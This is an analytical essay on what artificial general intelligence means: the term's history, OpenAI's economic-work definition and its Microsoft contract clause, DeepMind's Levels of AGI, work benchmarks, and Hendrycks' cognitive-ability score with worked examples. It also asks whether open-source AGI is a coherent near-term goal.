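# What artificial general intelligence means, and whether an open-source version is a coherent near-term goal

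## What do people mean by AGI, and by an open-source one?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine with broad mental ability at or above the human level. People disagree about whether such a machine already exists, partly because they disagree about what would count as one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have all stated that they intend to build it. Some organisations want an AGI that anyone may take, run, inspect and change, usually called "open-source AGI", whereas most of today's strongest AI is a service that one company rents out. Both "open-source" and "AGI" have competing definitions.

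### Where the term came from

Researchers wanted to build machines with general intelligence long before the term AGI existed. In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked for funds for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on what they called "artificial intelligence". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the conjecture behind their proposal, that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender, a critic of the field, regards the phrase "artificial intelligence" as marketing from the start, used to group problems that had little to do with one another. Either way, the founders were aiming for general intelligence, while by the late 1990s much of the field had narrower goals. Its showpiece was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only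 play chess.

In the same year Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the words "artificial general intelligence" in a conference paper. *Nanotechnology and International Security* is about arms races between states with self-replicating factories, and late in the paper Gubrud discusses AI as another route to the same danger. If machines could replace the people who run mines and plan battles, a government could create a war economy with a workforce that never tired or refused orders. Gubrud therefore had to specify which machines he meant. They would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or built like a brain.

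Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the term, and about five years later another group invented it again. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level ability, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but Goertzel and Pennachin disliked calling everybody else's systems weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already used that phrase for a claim about whether machines have minds. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, adds Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky to the discussion. It also says that Gubrud pointed out in an online AGI forum around 2005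 that he had used the words first.

The people who adopted the name AGI wanted to return to what Goertzel's survey *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014) calls "the original ambitious goals of the AI field". Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that the term worked as "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone outside the group was wasting their time. The group itself used AGI to mean a kind of research. Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel, introducing a volume on the field's foundations, described it as work that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability. They left the exact definition as a question for the field to study, and research can begin before that question is settled.

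Companies then adopted AGI as a goal. Legg co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, who told a San Francisco conference in August 2010, after some hesitation, that he meant to build AGI, according to a profile reposted by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE). OpenAI put the term into its charter in 2018, with a definition based on economically valuable work, and for some years declaring that AGI had arrived would have had legal consequences under its contract with Microsoft. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, which considers AGI close, opened an institute in September 2026 to study what comes after it. By then, senior figures at OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia were suggesting that AGI was already here.

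### Models, weights, harnesses and benchmarks

The machines in dispute are foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains on broad data and that people then use for many different tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek all run on them. To train a language model, a developer gives it a stretch of text, and the model predicts what comes next. A program compares the prediction with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make its next prediction a little better. The developer stops after an enormous number of repetitions, and the resulting numbers are the model's weights. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions or solve problems, which changes the weights again.

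A model's weights are stored in one or more files. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights up for download, while the developer of a closed model keeps them and lets customers send requests to the model over the internet.

On its own, a model only turns an input into an output. To repair a program or book a trip, it also needs a harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory and turns its outputs into actions. What people now call "an AI" is often a model together with its harness.

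Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them, often with human results for comparison. The scores are easy to misread. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warned in Scientific American that a machine that does well on a bar exam or school test may not be able to do what a person with the same score could. Exam designers can assume a lot about human candidates, and most of those assumptions may not hold for a model.

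### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Breadth of ability is distinct from level of ability. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, gives the pocket calculator as an example of something narrow but superhuman, and the first large language models as an example of something general that could barely put a sentence together. Narrow AI has a small range, however well it performs there. AGI needs a broad range and roughly human-level ability, while superintelligence lies far above that level. The idea of superintelligence goes back to the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass people in every intellectual activity and could design still better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

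In practice people mix these up. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complained to Musser that many who say AGI now mean superintelligence or consciousness. He defines AGI almost entirely by breadth, so he holds that it arrived with the language models of a few years ago. The US government has added to the confusion. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces a 29 September order in which President Donald Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use. Tewari's *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared this to renaming biology "eternal life technologies". In US official documents from late 2026, "super intelligence" may therefore refer to ordinary AI, such as a spam filter.

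### The choices behind every definition

Separating breadth from level still leaves many decisions about how to define AGI. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) reviewed the best-known definitions and argued that these decisions look technical but rest on views about which abilities matter and what machines are for. That seems right, and it explains why more data about the models does not settle the argument over what counts as AGI.

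The largest decision in defining AGI is what to measure. The options include the work a machine does, the mental abilities it has, and how fast it learns something new. Imagine a model that writes software as well as a professional, keeps no memory from one day to the next, and needs thousands of examples to learn a board game that a child picks up in an afternoon. Judged by its work, it does well. A checklist of mental abilities would show that it lacks long-term memory, and it would fail outright if intelligence were defined as efficient learning. Other definitions measure a machine's effects instead. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from an organisation that tests AI systems, lists two, based on $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world output.

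Definitions of AGI also differ in which humans they compare the machine with. A model that drafts contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers has reached human level by the first comparison but not by the second. METR requires a machine that can take over nearly all non-physical work, do it as well as an expert, and complete complicated projects that last for months. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale whose lowest AGI level requires only rough parity with unskilled people and whose highest requires outperforming every skilled person. Bostrom compares the machine with the combined intellectual capability of humanity.

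A definition of AGI also has to specify how broad a system's abilities must be, since nobody is good at everything. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, telling Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that different problems call for different abilities, some of which interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly. Even if she is right, "general" can still mean competence across an agreed list of tasks. The DeepMind ladder did not specify which tasks to use, or how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one.

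Common usage has shifted on whether the list should include physical tasks. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. A later test, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Robots kept failing at such tasks while computers got better at mathematics and chess, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. By Mitchell's account, definitions of AGI then narrowed to mental tasks, and later to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The change happened without much argument, and it made AGI a much easier target than Gubrud's machines, which had to be able to run a mine. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find the DeepMind group's exclusion of physical tasks mysterious, since it is no harder to check whether a robot has made coffee than whether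 a chatbot has written a good essay.

Finally, one has to say whether the model is being judged alone or with its harness. This can matter more than the choice of model. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. With a pass mark of, say, 90%, the same model would have failed in the first setup and passed in the second. This matters for an open AGI because someone who downloads the weights does not automatically get the software that produced the headline score.

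Researchers call the tests and thresholds that make a definition measurable its operationalisation. Most definitions of AGI are only partly operationalised, so informed people can look at the same system and disagree about whether it is already AGI.

### What "open" adds

Open-source software comes with its human-readable code and the right to use, study, modify and share it. A foundation model has no single equivalent of that code. The computer runs the model's weights, but they reveal little about how the developer produced them. Learning that requires the training program and a good description of the data. A model is open-weight if people can download its weights, even if the developer keeps everything else secret. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, calls a model open-source only if it comes with what people need to use, study,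 modify and share it. News reports and company announcements often call both kinds of model "open source".

### When is a goal coherent?

A goal is coherent if its parts do not conflict, if people could tell whether they had met it, and if something they do now can bring it closer. President Kennedy's 1961 goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out easily meets all three conditions. Landing and returning were compatible, the world could check the result, and spending money on rockets brought the goal closer. A coherent goal can still be unwise or unlikely to be met.

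Open-source AGI is a harder case, in large part because of the definitions. One definition identifies AGI with $100 billion in profits. A developer who gives its model away may never earn that much, however able the model is, so openness conflicts with reaching AGI under this definition. A definition based on mental abilities doesn't create that conflict. Judging whether the goal has been met requires a threshold for AGI and another for openness, and people dispute both. Developers can already train and release better open models, but whether this leads to an open AGI depends on what the remaining steps cost and whether anyone who completes them would still publish the result.

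"Near-term" is vaguer than Kennedy's deadline. Here it means within about five years, so by the end of 2031.

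## Can AGI be defined by the work a machine can do?

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is appealing because employers already judge people by their work, wages put a price on that work, and nobody has to settle what intelligence is first. It also ignores how a machine gets its results, so it could apply equally to a language model or a design nobody has thought of yet.

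OpenAI has not always used the charter's wording. Two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, wrote "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems" in *The OpenAI Mission* (2019). OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. Altman (2026) restated the company's mission in *Our principles* without defining AGI. But the charter's wording is the one people quote, and the one OpenAI put into a contract.

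### The charter's definition, clause by clause

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "economically valuable work" and does not exclude physical work. A language model cannot fit a boiler, so it matters whether physical work counts. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues guess that OpenAI did not mean to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They also point out that some things people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value.

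"Most" needs a unit. Suppose an economy has only five kinds of task, and employers spend $100 million a year on them.

| Task | Yearly wages | Does the machine outperform people? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' emails | $10 million | Yes |
| Bookkeeping | $15 million | Yes |
| Translating documents | $5 million | Yes |
| Managing projects | $40 million | No |
| Negotiating contracts | $30 million | No |

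The machine wins at three tasks out of five, or 60%, so it is an AGI if "most" refers to the number of tasks. Those three tasks account for only $30 million in wages, so if "most" refers to wages, the machine reaches 30% and is not an AGI. Both figures come from the same formula,

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the machine outperforms people at task $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the weight of the task. Counting tasks means setting every weight to 1.

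Another weakness of counting tasks is that the result depends on how the work is divided. If project management is split into scheduling, budgeting and hiring, none of which the machine does well, the machine wins at three tasks out of seven, or 43%. It no longer counts as an AGI, even though it hasn't changed and the wage-weighted figure is still 30%.

Wages are the better weights for that reason, but they change. Once a machine takes over translation, the price of translation falls towards the cost of running the machine, and translators' share of all wages shrinks. Recalculating the weights every year would keep shifting weight to the work machines still do badly, so a machine could improve for a long time without passing half. Fixing the weights at the wages of one year, say 2018, avoids this.

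The definition also depends on whether one counts tasks or whole jobs. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes an "Economic Turing Test" from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes the test for a job if it does the work without revealing that it is an AI and the employer decides to hire it. Mann sets the threshold at half of all jobs, weighted by money, and calls a system that reaches it "transformative AI". Whole jobs are a harder standard than tasks, because a machine could do nine-tenths of every job better than the person who holds it and still be unable to hold any job alone because it can't do the last tenth. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes the stricter reading of the charter, under which you would prefer to hire an AI for almost any job.

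A definition that uses "outperform" has to specify which human the machine must beat. Fletcher and Khan list the best person at the task, an average person and one picked at random. Cost also matters, because many clients would buy a machine's brief that took a minute and cost a dollar even if a lawyer's were slightly better. The comparison also depends on the human's tools. Morris and colleagues would rather compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none. An accountant in 2026 can use AI, so by the same reasoning a model would have to beat an accountant who is already using that model. It might fail to do so for years, even if no accountant could match it without AI.

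Finally, "highly autonomous" could mean that a system works for weeks without instructions, or only that nobody has to approve each step. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from ability. They describe six levels of autonomy, from a human doing everything to an AI acting fully independently, and stress that designers choose the level and may have good reason to choose a low one. Under the charter's wording, a company could keep a system from counting as AGI by requiring a person to approve all its decisions, even though its ability would be the same.

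The plural "systems" creates another loophole, since a collection of specialist systems, such as one for law and another for bookkeeping, could satisfy the charter together. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft uses the singular, "a highly autonomous system", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). That appears to require one system that does all the work.

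### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues tried to remove some of this vagueness by replacing a single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, the range of tasks at which it reaches a given level of performance. The examples in the table are theirs, from 2023.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example |
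|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online piecework by people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
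| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

A general system is rated at the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. If it codes at the 99th percentile but does most other things like an unskilled person, it is at Level 1. Morris and colleagues think Level 2 best matches many earlier ideas of AGI, but they put OpenAI's charter nearer Level 4, so a system could satisfy many definitions of AGI and still be about two levels short of OpenAI's. Their placement of the charter is debatable, because a system that beats the median worker at most jobs has also, in the ordinary sense, outperformed humans at them.

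The same percentile is a harder standard for some tasks than for others, because "skilled adults" are only those who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, Morris and colleagues would compare a system with adults who are literate and fluent in English. There are hundreds of millions of these, and the median one is not a professional writer, so a Level 2 system might not be good enough for anyone to hire as a writer. For drafting a patent application, nearly all the people with the skill are professionals, so Level 2 is a demanding standard.

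Morris and colleagues want a test to cover metacognitive tasks, which involve managing one's own thinking, as well as ordinary ones. Their examples are learning a new skill, knowing when to ask for help, and working out what other people know and want. They call learning essential to generality because no developer can prepare a system for everything users will ask of it. Knowing when to ask for help depends on calibration, which is how well a system predicts whether it will get something right. But they leave open whether a system must pass these tasks to reach a given level or whether the tasks just count toward the total. A model that does excellent office work but can't learn a new procedure might reach Level 2 if the tasks only count toward the total, but would fail if they were required.

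Morris and colleagues also leave the passing score open. Testers can easily show that a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. To show that it has, Morris and colleagues would have testers keep adding new tasks and require the system to pass a very high percentage, though probably not all, since no individual human could do that either. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that Morris and colleagues recognise only "narrow" and "general" systems. They propose five degrees of generality instead, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered. This scale would help classify the many systems in between, but it also requires a list of tasks.

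In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models "Emerging". They judged the models competent at short essays and simple coding but not in most areas, including mathematics and factual accuracy. A September 2025 revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept the 2023 rating and rated no newer models. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), written with Morris and Shane Legg, who worked on both papers, said that the field still had no clear framework for measuring progress. It illustrated its own proposal with three hypothetical systems.

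Google DeepMind's "Emerging" rating was for the models of 2023, though some people quote it as a verdict on today's. At least one reason for that rating no longer holds. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Whether Astra is at Level 2 depends on which other tasks are counted and how well it does on most of them.

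### How models do at real work

One way to avoid arguing about the list is to test models on work that people already get paid for. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) comes closest to the charter's definition. It covers 44 occupations, mostly done at a computer, chosen from the nine largest sectors of the US economy for their high total wages rather than their number of tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Others in the same occupation then compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. By December, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

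If "outperform" includes ties, and if these tasks represent valuable work, GPT-5.2 arguably met the charter's definition a year ago. Few people would accept that it did, partly because of how the test is designed. Each task is fully specified and comes with the files the model needs, and the model gets one attempt. In a real job, much of the difficulty is finding out what the client wants and adapting when they change their mind.

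*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 whole projects that freelancers had already completed for money, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

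Within about a month, one test of economically valuable work suggested that AI was close to matching professionals, and another suggested that it could hardly replace any. Developers have since replaced the models tested, so the scores don't show what the models of late 2026 can do, but they do show how much the results depend on the choice of tasks.

METR measures the length of tasks instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks, most of them in software, that ranged from seconds to many hours. They ran models on the same tasks and fitted a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. A simple form of the curve is

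$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the human time and $k$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the model's time horizon at 50% success. The horizon at 80% is shorter. If $k = 1$, it is a quarter of $h$. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model runs for two hours, since it may finish in minutes.

METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Its initial estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. The 50% horizon had more than doubled in three months, while the 80% horizon had barely changed. An employer might care more about the 80% horizon. If a job consists of five consecutive tasks and nobody corrects mistakes, a worker with an 80% chance of success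 at each task finishes the job about a third of the time, compared with about 3% of the time for a worker with a 50% chance.

Long tasks were also among the weaknesses Todd listed when GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were current. He thought models were worse than almost anyone at managing things that take more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, at visual navigation, and at learning from experience over long periods. He judged that AI had "clearly not reached" the charter's threshold, since it was not yet true that an employer would prefer an AI for almost any job.

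OpenAI has since reported results for GPT-6 Astra on several tests of this general kind, which the AGI Society lists. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. OSWorld 2.0 succeeds OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark that gave models control of a real desktop computer and instructions such as changing a setting or editing a spreadsheet. A script then checked whether the computer had ended up in the right state. People completed about 72% of the original tasks, so a score well below 100% could still be human level, although that baseline doesn't carry over to a new set of tasks.

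All four scores are far below Astra's 97.6% in research mathematics. None of them is a direct answer to the charter's question. Astra's 72.6% is a share of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. To judge from that score whether Astra can do "most economically valuable work", one would need to know how much paid work those tasks represent and how well the people who do that work would score.

### The AGI clause

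For almost seven years, a good deal of money depended on these ambiguities. On 22 July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion in it. In return, OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so Microsoft's rights would not extend to an AGI. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It used the charter's definition of AGI, changed only from plural to singular.

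OpenAI gave the board of its nonprofit the power to decide when the definition was met. The board had six members when VentureBeat reported on the arrangement in late 2023. One party to the contract could therefore end the other's rights by announcing that it had built an AGI. The definition's wording would not have constrained the board much. Fletcher and Khan note that Musk's filings claimed that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI.

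A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft added a profit threshold to the definition of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site that had seen documents OpenAI gave to investors. According to these documents, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. Neither company had published the agreement.

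Profit is a poor measure of general intelligence, although accountants can check it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. The reported threshold concerns the ability to generate profits, which a company might have before earning them, but OpenAI would probably have had to earn much of the money to prove that ability to Microsoft. Fletcher and Khan add that such a threshold changes the companies' incentives even if the technology stays the same, and may reward delay and vagueness. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would benefit from a late declaration or none at all.

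On 28 October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that the companies had agreed on a different solution, in which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Less now depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, because Microsoft's rights to its models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI. But Microsoft's exclusive rights would still end with AGI, and its share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel had verified the claim. The announcement did not name the experts or specify what evidence would persuade them. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, as The Decoder noted.

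The panel's role lasted six months. On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in force. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and the published terms are consistent with his reading. None of those terms depended on whether OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was right when he said in September that he thought AGI had arrived.

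This history is some evidence against the charter's definition, but companies renegotiate for many reasons, and with so much money at stake they might have fought over any definition. Still, they had lawyers, access to the models and good reason to make the wording precise. Instead, they tried a board's judgement, then reportedly a profit figure, then a panel, and finally stopped making payments depend on AGI.

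### Ability and economic effect

The profit threshold is an extreme case of a general problem, which is that a machine's economic effect depends on adoption, price and law as well as on what it can do. A system that diagnosed illness better than most doctors would have little effect if the law required a doctor to make every diagnosis, if hospitals couldn't connect it to their records, or if it cost more to run than a doctor earns. Morris and colleagues therefore insist that a definition of AGI should concern potential, not deployment. On their view, a system that can demonstrably do the work is an AGI even if nobody uses it.

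OpenAI says that much of what models can do goes unused, a gap it calls a "capability overhang". It reports that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user. METR expects that even a true AGI's effect on jobs and wages would depend on how fast people adopt it and what regulators allow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a general-purpose technology changes society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to complementary inventions.

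The reply is that people care about AGI because of its effects. Todd argues that an AI with a narrower range than a human remains a tool, whereas one that can do nearly everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce, and might speed up economic growth enormously. If that is why AGI matters, it makes sense to look for those effects directly. Holden Karnofsky's definition of "transformative AI" does this by referring to AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. An advantage of this definition is that it includes a system that is brilliant at scientific research but bad at most other jobs.

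But as Todd concedes, the label doesn't help predict which systems will be transformative. A government that wants to prepare for AGI, or a company deciding whether to release one, needs to know before the growth figures come in. For that purpose, it is better to define AGI by ability and use its effects as a check. If a machine passes every accounting test and is cheap and legal to use, but accounting firms still hardly use it after several years, the tests have probably missed something accountants do.

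Morris and colleagues think that the charter's definition implies deployment, because a system realises economic value only when someone uses it. That seems too harsh, since a trial can show that a machine outperforms people at a job before anyone deploys it. The definition would be usable if it specified a fixed list of jobs with wages from a fixed year, a comparison group, a required reliability and a maximum cost. These choices would be somewhat arbitrary, and OpenAI has never made them.

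The cost of a model with downloadable weights would have to include the hardware that users need to run it. Its economic effect would also be harder to see than a closed model's, because the gains would be spread across the financial accounts of everyone who used it. A test of ability avoids that difficulty, since anyone with the weights, a harness and enough hardware could run the test.

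## Can AGI be defined by a profile of mental abilities?

One can test a machine for the mental abilities that people bring to any job, instead of counting the jobs it can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", meaning both the breadth and the level of that adult's abilities. Its 33 authors, led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew. The definition leaves out physical skills. It also keeps economic value separate, because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

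### Ten abilities from human testing

For over a century psychologists have given people sets of mental tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on a test of memory for digits also tend to do well on one for words, both tests probably measure the same ability. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory organises these findings into three levels. Dozens of narrow skills are at the bottom, and broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory are in the middle. A single general factor is at the top, because people who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in the others. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

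Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities from the theory. Each contributes up to 10 points to an "AGI score", and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

The definition comes with task descriptions and examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can run the tests by hand. A model earns its two points for science by getting the top grade on US Advanced Placement exams, which high-school students take, in any two of physics, chemistry and biology. Testers measure inductive reasoning with Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve working out the rule behind a pattern of shapes. They present the puzzles both in pictures and in words, and full marks require a score at the 90th percentile for humans. To test long-term memory, a tester might give the model a 3,000-word story, then give it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then ask about the plot in a new session with external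 tools switched off.

These requirements are stricter than the definition. Many well-educated adults score below the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, and many could not do the competition algebra or multivariable calculus. One point is for generating short videos, which no human can do unaided. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not a typical graduate. A system could therefore match a typical well-educated adult and still score well below 100%.

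### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

The published results are for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
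| Working memory | Holding and manipulating information | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information across sessions | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
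| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point lead comes from sight and hearing, for which GPT-4 scored zero. The total does not measure how much of the work towards AGI is finished, since the last few points could take longer to gain than all the others.

In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website. The score could not reflect some of the progress since GPT-5. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so newer models' ability to do research-level mathematics would not add any points. Better memory would add up to ten points. Learning from experience over long periods, which researchers call continual learning, was one of the weaknesses on Todd's list, and DeepSeek has made it a research aim.

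### Does a notebook count as memory?

A model without long-term memory can still seem to have it. Its context window, the text it can take in at once, may be large enough for an entire code base or months of correspondence, and the software around it can search a database and paste in text that looks relevant. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. They argue that long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and don't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Their memory tests therefore exclude external tools, though the researchers would accept a built-in module that kept adjusting the model's weights as it learned.

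This rule is hard to apply consistently. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which also uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in reasoning, and nobody subtracts points for that. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves allow internet search in the test of current affairs. Expense does not separate real abilities from workarounds either, since training a model is itself very expensive.

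Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes an experiment to settle such cases. Testers would run the system with all its aids, then with damaged ones, such as a database with 30% of its entries missing or corrupted, and finally with none. If performance drops by less than 20 percentage points at each step, the aid extends an ability the system already has. If performance collapses, the aid was compensating for a missing ability.

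This would be useful to anyone who relies on the system, because databases do fail. But it is a less convincing test of whether the ability is real. A person who lost their hippocampus, which people need to form new memories, would also do very badly on a memory test, and we wouldn't conclude that their earlier ability to remember wasn't real. If a machine's memory is in a file that is always available when the machine runs, removing the file may be more like removing part of a person's brain than taking away their notebook.

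A system that passes all ten parts unaided would have a strong claim to being an AGI, but not every AGI would necessarily pass. Several programs, none impressive alone, could form a system that learns, plans and converses as well as any graduate. That system would fail the test if its programs were disconnected, even though it never has to work that way.

### Averages and zeros

Adding up the points lets excellent mathematics compensate for having no memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this themselves. A system with a total of 90% and nothing for memory storage would, they write, suffer from a form of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps a single number but changes how it is calculated, using the generalised mean

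$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores and the exponent $p$ controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. Lower values of $p$ give more influence to the low scores. The formula does not work at $p = 0$, where one uses the geometric mean instead, which is the $n$th root of all the scores multiplied together. At $p = -1$ the result is the harmonic mean.

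On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The table shows their generalised mean at four exponents, and what it would be if the memory storage score were 30 instead of 0.

| Exponent | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30 for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 57% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 57% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 54% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 49% |

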